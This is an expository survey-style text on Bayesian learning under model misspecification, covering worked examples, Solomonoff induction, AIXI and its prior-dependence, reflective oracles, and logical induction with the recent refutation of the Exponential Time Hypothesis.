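
Without a fixed distribution, there may be no closest hypothesis. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias, that the flips are independent, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

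If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the forecast approaches 1/2. The learner misses the pattern, but its forecast matches the long-run share of heads and does little harm. Now suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

| Run just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | Next run |
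|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

The forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and it favors the wrong side for about the first third of each run. In the run of 32 tails, for instance, the forecast for heads doesn't fall to one half until the eleventh tail.

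Meanwhile the learner grows more confident. After ten runs, or 1,023 flips, it is about 95% sure that the bias lies between 0.30 and 0.36, but the next 1,024 flips all come up heads. If it bet on the side it thought likelier, it would still win about two-thirds of the time. But someone who guessed that each flip would repeat the last one would be wrong only once per run.

The designers could add hypotheses about runs, which would handle this coin but not every coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a construction by the AI researcher Shane Legg that defeats any forecaster. Each flip lands on whichever side the forecaster considers less likely. Ties aside, the forecaster gets every flip wrong, even though the sequence is deterministic and someone who knew the forecaster's method could predict it. Proposed remedies include a prior over every computable world and learning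 rules that guard against the worst case.

### When the agent's actions shape its data

Which false hypothesis is closest to the truth can depend on how an agent acts, whereas a learner watching coin flips has no effect on the outcomes. Economists began studying this dependence well before there were AI agents, and *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) points out that constant experimentation does not remove it when the model is wrong.

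*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses an agent that uses Thompson sampling, a common learning method in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. In one application, the agent is a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose the firm believes that each extra dollar on the price p loses it one sale, but isn't sure whether demand is 12 − p, for which the best price is $6, or 8 − p, for which the best price is $4. The firm is wrong about how sensitive its customers are to price, so neither hypothesis is true. Two possible true demand curves lead to very different results.

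| True average demand | Sales at $6 (predictions: 6 or 2) | Sales at $4 (predictions: 8 or 4) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 4.5, which favours 12 − p | 5.5, which favours 8 − p | Settles on one price for good |
| 15 − 2p | 3, which favours 8 − p | 7, which favours 12 − p | Keeps switching |

In the first row, charging each price produces evidence for the hypothesis under which that price is better. Early luck determines which price the firm settles on. If it settles on $4, it earns $22 per period instead of $27, and further data strengthen its belief in the wrong hypothesis. In the second row, charging each price produces evidence against the hypothesis under which that price is better, so the firm never stops switching, and it loses $10 whenever it charges $6. Its regret, the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by always charging the better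 price, grows in proportion to time.

Dai and colleagues prove that when an agent has two hypotheses that recommend different actions, the only other possibility is that one hypothesis fits the data better whichever action the agent takes, and the agent then converges to that hypothesis. The pattern depends on how the hypotheses are wrong, and they find much the same pattern for other decision rules based on a posterior. More data will not solve the firm's problem in either row.

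### Learning more slowly

In the examples so far, the learner had no good hypothesis to find. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that a misspecified learner can fail to find a good hypothesis even when it has one. They simulated data in which an outcome depends weakly on four of 50 variables. Half of the data points were "easy", meaning that all the variables and the outcome were exactly zero. The rest were noisy. The learner wrongly assumed that the noise was equally strong at every data point, but its hypothesis class included the correct relationship between the variables and the outcome.

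Standard Bayesian learning favoured models with far too many variables, predicted poorly and overestimated its own accuracy, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct line and should have helped. It recovered only with very large samples, and it did worse with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the assumption about noise was true, extra variables did no harm.

The problem arises because a Bayesian forecast averages over many hypotheses, and the average can behave unlike any of them. Here, roughly speaking, many overcomplicated hypotheses make similar predictions at the easy points and different ones elsewhere, so their average imitates the uneven noise that no single hypothesis allows for. Bayes' rule therefore gives these hypotheses more weight, although each one poorly describes how the variables affect the outcome.

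Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly from the data. They raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and with η = 0 the learner never changes its prior. With η = 0.5, one silent reading of the crack detector would lower the robot's probability for "weak" from 10% to 5%, rather than to 2.4% as in ordinary conditioning.

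Their algorithm, SafeBayes, picks the learning rate by going through the data in order. For each candidate rate, it measures how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict the next outcome, and it keeps the rate with the lowest total loss. It scores hypotheses individually because their averaged prediction can be good even when the hypotheses themselves are bad. Choosing the learning rate by Bayesian methods did not work nearly as well.

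In the simulations, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their example was "evilly chosen", and they leave open how often real data cause the same problem. The remedy also assumes that the hypothesis class contains a useful hypothesis. With a learning rate of 0.4, the robot at the bridge with the missing bolts would still become just as sure of the wrong answer, but after 250 readings instead of 100.

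### A world bigger than the learner

A richer hypothesis class may not solve these problems. Under Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024), the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent may lack the capacity to represent the best fixed solution, and it should keep adjusting an approximate one instead. In the coin example, the agent would give more weight to recent flips. Laplace's rule weights all flips equally, so the forecast moves less and less as the flips add up. A Bayesian can also keep adjusting, by including hypotheses in which the bias changes, but its hypotheses about how the bias changes can be wrong too.

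*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives this hypothesis a mathematical form, using a model in which the environment runs the agent. An example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change according to a simple local rule and can carry out any computation. An agent that occupies a finite part of the grid has finite memory, so however large it is, it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour.

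They also define "interactivity", which measures how much an agent's past behaviour helps predict its future behaviour when that behaviour is complex. They prove that an agent that tries to maximize a practical version of this measure is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The result about stopping follows almost directly from the definition, because the practical version measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, and an agent that stops learning scores zero. The proof does not establish that a delivery robot must keep learning to deliver parcels well. The point about finite capacity is more general and more damaging for a Bayesian agent.

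An agent embedded in its world in this way will find it hard to have a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a convergence theorem for embedded Bayesian agents whose hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agent's own behaviour. But the theorem requires the prior to give some probability to the actual universe, with the agent in it.

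### Can an agent do without a model?

If every model the agent can hold is false, it might seem better to use none. Many AI systems are "model-free", meaning they learn which actions work without an explicit component that predicts each action's effects. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that building an agent without a world model doesn't avoid the problem. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n steps in sequence, and whose chance of success at every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Anyone who observes which actions this agent chooses for which goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment, even if nobody built a model into it.

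The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a certain door opens when the robot pushes it. We could let the robot choose between two goals, that the door open at most 5 times in 20 pushes or that it open more than 5 times. A competent robot will go for the likelier one, which tells us roughly whether the door opens more than a quarter of the time. By changing the threshold, we can narrow down the answer. If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

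√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 51 steps, the method recovers the probability of a result that happens half the time to within about 0.11. An agent that handles longer goals or fails less often must have a more accurate implicit model. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

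The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the same bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at most things while its behaviour reflects no knowledge of a disaster that happens one time in a hundred. The guarantee also doesn't cover agents that care only about the result of their next action, which need no model.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities, so it applies to something close to a small world. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be tighter in more realistic settings. They conclude that where no one can learn how the world works well enough to plan over many steps, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to learn some of what it needs along the way. A model-free agent is in the same position, and its designers also can't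 inspect its assumptions directly. The theorem does not require the agent to store its model as a probability distribution or to update it by conditioning, so an agent could meet its conditions without being Bayesian.

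## Can a prior over every computable world solve the problem?

A Bayesian learner runs into problems when the truth is missing from its hypothesis class. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a class so broad that it would rarely leave out the truth. It contains every process that a computer program can generate, including random ones. If the world follows any computable law, a learner that uses this class gives the truth some prior probability (a "grain of truth"), and its designers don't have to guess the kind of law in advance.

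### Shorter programs get more weight

The class is infinite, so the learner can't treat all its members as equally likely. Solomonoff favoured the simple ones. If the shortest program for a hypothesis ν is K(ν) bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a record x is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give it:

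ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

This sum is Solomonoff's mixture, and forecasting with it is Solomonoff induction. The probability it gives x is roughly the chance that a computer's output begins with x when its program is a series of random coin flips. A short program can output the positions of a drawbridge that goes up every third morning. If the positions follow no pattern, a program for 1,000 mornings needs about 1,000 bits to list them.

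No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. If μ is the true hypothesis, then

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

This is the dominance inequality, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows how it limits the learner's total error. Suppose the drawbridge follows a fixed timetable whose program is 100 bits long. The true program gives the actual record a probability of 1, so the mixture's probability for that record never falls below 2^(−100). Each morning multiplies the mixture's probability by p, the probability it gave to the bridge's actual position. The sum of −ln p over all mornings is therefore at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. Since −ln p is never less than 1 − p, the probabilities that the robot gives to wrong positions also add up to at most about 69, however long it keeps forecasting. The halving argument used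 for a finite list of timetables also limits the number of outright wrong predictions to about the length of the program, here 100.

If the world involves chance, a similar limit applies to the gap between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits Solomonoff with the first such result, which limits the expected total of the squared gaps. Losses from decisions are also limited, provided the loss from each forecast is at most 1. If someone who knew the true probabilities would expect to lose 10,000 in total, a learner facing a 100-bit world should expect to lose at most about 12,500.

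These limits weaken as the true program gets longer. If the shortest program for the robot's surroundings has a billion bits, the theorem allows a billion mistakes and doesn't restrict when they happen.

### Why no program can compute the mixture

Shane Legg's coin, which always lands on the side that a forecaster considers less likely, defeats any forecaster that a program can run. If a program could compute the mixture's forecasts, a slightly longer program could simulate the coin that defeats them, so the coin would be among the mixture's own hypotheses. The mixture could then make only finitely many mistakes on the coin, yet it would be wrong on nearly every flip. This contradiction shows that no program can compute the mixture's forecasts. The same argument applies to any forecaster whose total error is finite on every computable sequence.

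Kusum (2026) describes a related obstacle in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. No program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else, because no general method can tell whether a program will keep making predictions or get stuck. Solomonoff's class therefore includes programs that get stuck. The mixture's forecasts are still limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the right number, but in general we can't tell how close the current guess is.

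Giving the learner an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can settle, doesn't help if the oracle's answers are deterministic. Programs that consult the oracle make up a larger class of worlds, and the learner can't compute the ideal mixture over that class, even with the oracle.

### From forecasts to actions

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return percepts. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under the mixture of these programs. If it has m steps to live, its choice at step t is

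a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

Each sum runs over the percepts the world might return, and each "max" picks the agent's best next action. The last factor is the mixture's probability of the percepts, given the actions. This formula takes "Look before you leap" to the extreme that Savage thought preposterous. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argued that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but called it a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm.

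### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the universal machine that runs it. In principle, this matters little for prediction. A compiler can translate between machines' languages, so *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. But the constant can be large, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bounds as large as you like.

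AIXI doesn't have even this protection. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable policy, such as "always take the detour", and build a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. They add a hypothesis under which the world behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts as long as the robot takes the detour. If the robot ever does anything else, it enters what they call "hell", where its reward is zero forever.

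Suppose this hypothesis has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, and value runs from 0 to 1. While the robot takes the detour, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the odds between them. The robot believes that crossing the bridge leads to hell with probability 10/11, so the expected value of crossing is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the robot expects more than 0.1 from the detour, it will never cross.

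This "dogmatic prior" still gives every computable world some probability. On the corresponding machine, ordinary programs are only a few bits longer than before, so the limit on a predictor's mistakes would rise by only a few. But an agent never sees the evidence that would correct the prior, so the damage is permanent. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly guessed bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

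Leike and Hutter also show that whether AIXI is optimal depends on the machine used to define its prior. One proposed measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure built on another. Across all computable worlds, no policy dominates any other, so the fact that none dominates AIXI doesn't support choosing it. For any two policies, some world rewards the first and punishes the second from the moment they differ.

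A natural choice of machine would help, but nobody has found one. If we require a short compiler to or from some reference machine, we still have to choose the reference machine. Extra exploration is a more promising remedy. An agent called BayesExp eventually does as well as possible on average, whichever machine its designers choose. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, so the robot would sometimes have to cross bridges that it believed would collapse.

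With Solomonoff's prior, an agent's designers therefore don't need to list hypotheses, but they must still choose a prior, and a bad choice can be disastrous.

### Worlds that contain other agents

AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds in its hypothesis class. The class therefore leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI, and the first AIXI's prior gives such a world zero probability. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the general form of this "grain of truth problem" in 1993. Solving it requires a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are unsure which member of the class they face.

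Small solutions are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown day, or until its opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is another strategy of the same kind. But the players can't learn about any opponent who behaves differently.

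*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategies to the hypothesis class one at a time doesn't work. If we add the first agent's best strategy to the second agent's hypotheses, the second agent's beliefs change, and its best strategy may change too. We must then add that new strategy to the first agent's hypotheses, which may change the first agent's best strategy, and so on.

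In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way out of this loop using what they called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can also consult the oracle. A program can ask whether another program's probability of printing 1 is greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if it is greater and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

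The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead picks yes or no with equal probability, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and a random answer is allowed in that case. When a program runs forever without printing anything, the oracle also assigns the missing probability, so every program yields a complete set of forecasts.

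An agent with such an oracle can ask it which of two actions has the higher expected reward and let it break ties. The agent's strategy is then a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class of strategies that other agents consider possible.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove that this solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem for a class that includes every computable strategy. Bayesian players who know a game's rules and play it repeatedly come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing sides almost at random.

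If the players don't know the rules, Bayesian agents may explore too little, as the dogmatic AIXI does. The proof for this case uses agents that follow Thompson sampling and act on each sampled hypothesis for a while. The probability that each agent's strategy is close to the best response then approaches 1.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so ordinary programs can approximate these strategies as closely as we like, though we can't tell how close a given approximation is. The requirement that all the players share the same oracle is more awkward. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify in general, but suggest that it might suit the parts of a single mind or members of a common culture.

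The result for matching pennies also depends on exact ties. A rational player randomizes only if both sides look equally good, and in an earlier impossibility theorem, adding a small random number to each payoff almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the theorem because their class of games does not allow arbitrary real-number payoffs. The restriction is mathematically legitimate, but it makes the result less reassuring for robots whose payoffs depend on physical quantities such as travel time.

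### Agents that predict themselves

A simpler repair, "Joint AIXI", stops separating the agent from its world. It treats the whole record of actions and percepts as one sequence and applies Solomonoff's mixture to it. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what can be proved. Since the agent's actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class, they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

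They found that the mixture can fail in a very simple world, where the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some sequences of actions, its forecasts never settle on this rule. These sequences can't be computable, but a person could still easily predict the rewards.

However, Wyeth and Hutter found that a small change fixes this case. Because some programs get stuck, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Rescaling them at each step to add up to 1 lets the mixture learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions are taken. It is unknown whether this extends to environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions. The rescaled mixture is still not computable.

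Kusum proves a stronger result for a predictor with a reflective oracle. Suppose every second bit in a sequence copies the one before, and the other bits follow no computable law. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that uses the copying rule for the copied bits and the predictor's forecasts for the rest. The predictor's class includes this hybrid, so dominance limits how much better the hybrid can do than the predictor, and the limit grows with the length of the rule's description. Kusum also shows that when a rule gives only a range of probabilities, the predictor's forecasts approach that range.

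This matters in a large world because a robot could learn how its crack detector responds to cracks without having a correct hypothesis about the weather or the traffic. This repair relaxes the requirement for a complete true description more than the others do, but it still needs the oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the oracle with a "Reflective Universal Inductor", a predictor that can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, and each one describes the agent's own behaviour along with everything else. The agents come to predict one another accurately, and each ends up with a policy that is nearly the best by its own beliefs. But the proof does not provide a practical algorithm, and Legg's coin shows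 that no program can compute the predictor exactly, because it must do well in every computable universe.

Agents that predict their own actions can also treat those actions as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of the same robot play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a robot assigns probability q to its copy making the same choice, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

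Meulemans and colleagues add that a universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it a higher probability. Many decision theorists would still defect, because one robot's choice doesn't cause the other's. A grain of truth makes the robots' forecasts accurate, but it doesn't settle whether they should treat their own choices as evidence about each other's.

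### What if a program stops predicting?

The programs that get stuck also make it unclear how to calculate expected reward. Suppose a program predicts that the robot's parcel will arrive on time with probability 0.6 and late with probability 0.3, and then gets stuck, leaving 0.1 unassigned. AIXI's usual formula counts no further reward for that 0.1, as if the agent had died.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The program has said nothing about what comes next, so it is compatible with every way of sharing out the 0.1, and these possibilities form a set of probability distributions. They evaluate an act with the Choquet integral, which for a utility f that is never negative is

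∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to a utility of at least b, without counting any of the missing probability. Suppose an on-time parcel is worth 10, a late one 4, and the worst possible outcome 0. Then ν(f ≥ b) is 0.9 for b up to 4 and 0.6 for b between 4 and 10, so the integral is 4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.2. This is the expected utility when all of the missing 0.1 goes to the worst outcome, so no other way of distributing it gives a lower value.

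If the lowest reward is zero, treating the missing probability as ignorance gives AIXI the same values as treating it as death. Otherwise, the two interpretations can lead to different actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before that reward arrives. The first reward has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3 if the missing probability is treated as death. If it is treated as ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy.

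If the value is defined with the Choquet integral, a program can approximate it from below under suitable conditions, which isn't always possible with the usual formula when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

### Is the ideal the right kind of thing?

All these agents need unlimited computation. Their defenders reply that they are ideals for real agents to approximate. Richard Ngo disputes this in *Against strong bayesianism*, where he rejects the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should guide our thinking about less capable agents.

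Ngo imagines a gigantic lookup table that lists the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years. It would behave like a perfect superintelligence, but studying it would teach us little about thinking, because it doesn't think. Ngo thinks we shouldn't expect to learn much about reasoning from Solomonoff's predictor either, because simulating every possible universe is a different operation from reasoning, even if it happens to give the same answers in the infinite limit.

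The essay also includes a dialogue in which Alice, trying to become more like an ideal Bayesian, asks whether she should consider every sceptical hypothesis, calculate her probabilities to many digits and stop testing her ideas by making predictions. Bob, the Bayesian, answers that far-fetched hypotheses are mostly a waste of her limited time, that rough probabilities are usually good enough, and that making predictions guards against explaining away the results afterwards. Ngo concludes that this advice rests mostly on intuition, and that useful habits such as starting from base rates can be justified without the ideal.

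Several readers defended the ideal in the comments. One compared Solomonoff's predictor to the Carnot engine, a heat engine of maximum efficiency that nobody can build but that a good engine designer should know about. Another said that physicists learn a great deal about gases by studying the limit of infinitely many particles. Ngo replied that without abstractions that have been tested against real intelligence, it is easy to overestimate the relevance of the best available mathematics, because proofs are the only things that look like concrete progress. The response was that Bayesianism already models intelligence well in many kinds of situations, and that a better theory should agree with it wherever it works.

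The comparison with the Carnot engine works better for prediction than for action. Solomonoff's theorem sets a standard that changes only by a constant from one machine to another, and it explains why a learner should favour simple hypotheses. AIXI offers no such standard, because a different machine can turn the best policy into one of the worst. Neither ideal helps a robot with a limited processor decide which calculations to do first, since both assume it can do them all.

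## How can an agent hold good beliefs when it cannot work out all their consequences?

Like AIXI, the axioms of probability assume that an agent can do every calculation. If A implies B, an agent that obeys the axioms must consider B at least as probable as A. Suppose the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies this one, and the agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must be just as sure of that. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

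Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give each of the ten values a probability of about 10%, but the axioms forbid this. They also don't cover uncertainty that comes from unfinished calculation, which is common in machines. A robot may be unsure whether a bridge is weak because it hasn't inspected the bridge, or because it has all the measurements and hasn't finished the stress calculation. Bayes' rule describes how the robot should change its beliefs after inspecting the bridge, but not after finishing the calculation.

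The Dutch book argument strengthens the demand that an agent work out all the consequences of its beliefs. Suppose an agent has not computed a certain digit of pi, and is willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. A bookie who has computed the digit knows which side of the bet to take and can win the agent's money. The agent's only sure protection is to know the digit too.

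### A hypothesis that turned out to be false

Computer scientists have long relied on mathematical claims they couldn't prove. In a problem called 3-SAT, a computer must decide whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. A stronger version, SETH, holds that when the conditions are long enough, no algorithm does substantially better than trying every setting. Many theorems have the form "if ETH is true, this other problem is also hard".

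In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that both hypotheses are false. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n) steps, and that this exponent grows more slowly than n. A Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies also wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

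Because ETH is provably false, the probability axioms required everyone to give it a probability of zero from the start. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains Bill Gasarch's notes from two years earlier on why people believed it. Many researchers had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which Gasarch thought was worth noting but wasn't mathematical evidence, and the other reasons were opinions. After the refutation, he suggested a weaker replacement, that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1.

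It is hard to make sense of conditional theorems if an agent is logically omniscient. For example, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no computer can check whether any two of n vectors are orthogonal in substantially fewer than n² steps. Before SETH was refuted, someone who knew this theorem and gave SETH a probability of 80% had to give the claim about vectors at least 80%. The refutation removes that minimum, but as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true implications. An omniscient agent can't reason this way, because it gives SETH a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on something with probability zero is ordinarily undefined.

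### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues relax the Dutch book standard by limiting the bookie's computing time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a short version of the definitions that set out their test, the logical induction criterion.

Each sentence of a formal language has a share that works like the $1 tickets in the Dutch book argument. Every day the agent sets new share prices, which represent its probabilities for the sentences. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

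A trader is a program that reads the day's prices and places orders. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also change continuously as prices change. A trader's holdings have a possible value for each way of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences that is consistent with the proofs so far, using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, over time, the possible values of its holdings have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed loss. An agent is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices.

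Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in "this digit is a 7", for one distant digit of π after another. A trader can sell one share, wait for the prover to settle that digit, and then sell the next. It gains 30 cents about nine times in ten and loses 70 cents otherwise, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. Only a price near 10 cents leaves no steady profit, unless some trader has a fast way of predicting the digits.

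Traders also make prices consistent with one another before anyone knows the answer. Once the prover has proved that a digit has exactly one value from 0 to 9, a trader can make a Dutch book against the market if the prices of the ten shares don't add up to $1.

### How to build a logical inductor

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) outline the construction in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. A program lists the possible traders one after another and gives each a budget, with the budgets adding up to a finite sum. On day t it collects the orders of the first t traders and ignores any order that could leave a trader in debt under some assignment that still fits the proofs. It then searches the rational numbers for prices at which the remaining buy and sell orders almost cancel out.

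A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided orders change continuously with the price. Without this condition, some sentences could have no such price. One example is "the price of this share today is below 50 cents", where the share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit whatever the price. A trader with continuous orders has to reduce them gradually around that point, and the price of such sentences settles close to 50 cents. Reflective oracles use random answers for a similar purpose.

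No trader can exploit these prices. The traders' orders almost cancel out, and the error that the program allows halves every day, so together they can make only a limited profit. If one trader could exploit the prices, its profits would be unlimited, and so would the total, because the others can't lose more than their budgets.

### What the prices learn

Every price eventually converges, because if the price of a share kept moving between 30 and 50 cents, a trader could buy at 30 and sell at 50 forever. The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. They are 1 for sentences that the prover eventually proves, 0 for those it refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for those it can neither prove nor refute. They also dominate Solomonoff's mixture, up to a constant factor, even though an ordinary program can compute the prices for any given day.

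Logical inductors often learn patterns well before the prover confirms them. If a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the market learns to put a high price on the claim that each output will do so, without waiting for the run to finish. Its prices are also calibrated in the long run. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced at about 30 cents converges, it converges to about 30%.

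A logical inductor also trusts its own later prices. Its current probability for a sentence about a long calculation, given that the sentence's price will be above 90 cents after much more computing, is roughly 90% or more. A robot with this property would have a reason to finish its stress calculation before crossing, if it had time.

### The guarantees come late

These results concern what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if we replaced its prices on the first billion days with nonsense, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently, and the known bounds on how long it takes to learn are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets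 no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computing a task requires.

A guarantee that holds only eventually can be useless in practice, as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) illustrates. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

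Logical induction also works better for a long series of similar questions than for a single important one. It is obvious which claims are similar to one about a digit of π, but not which are similar to a famous conjecture. One example is the open question of whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether computers can quickly find any solution they can quickly check. In 2018 the computer scientist Ryan Williams put the probability that P equals NP at 20%, partly because complexity theory had produced surprises before. In *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow considered that nearly 20 points too high, and objected that people who argue this way pick out the surprises and ignore the many theorems that turned out as expected. A logical inductor would get the answer right if its prover ever settled the question, but the logical induction criterion doesn't determine a sensible probability for today.

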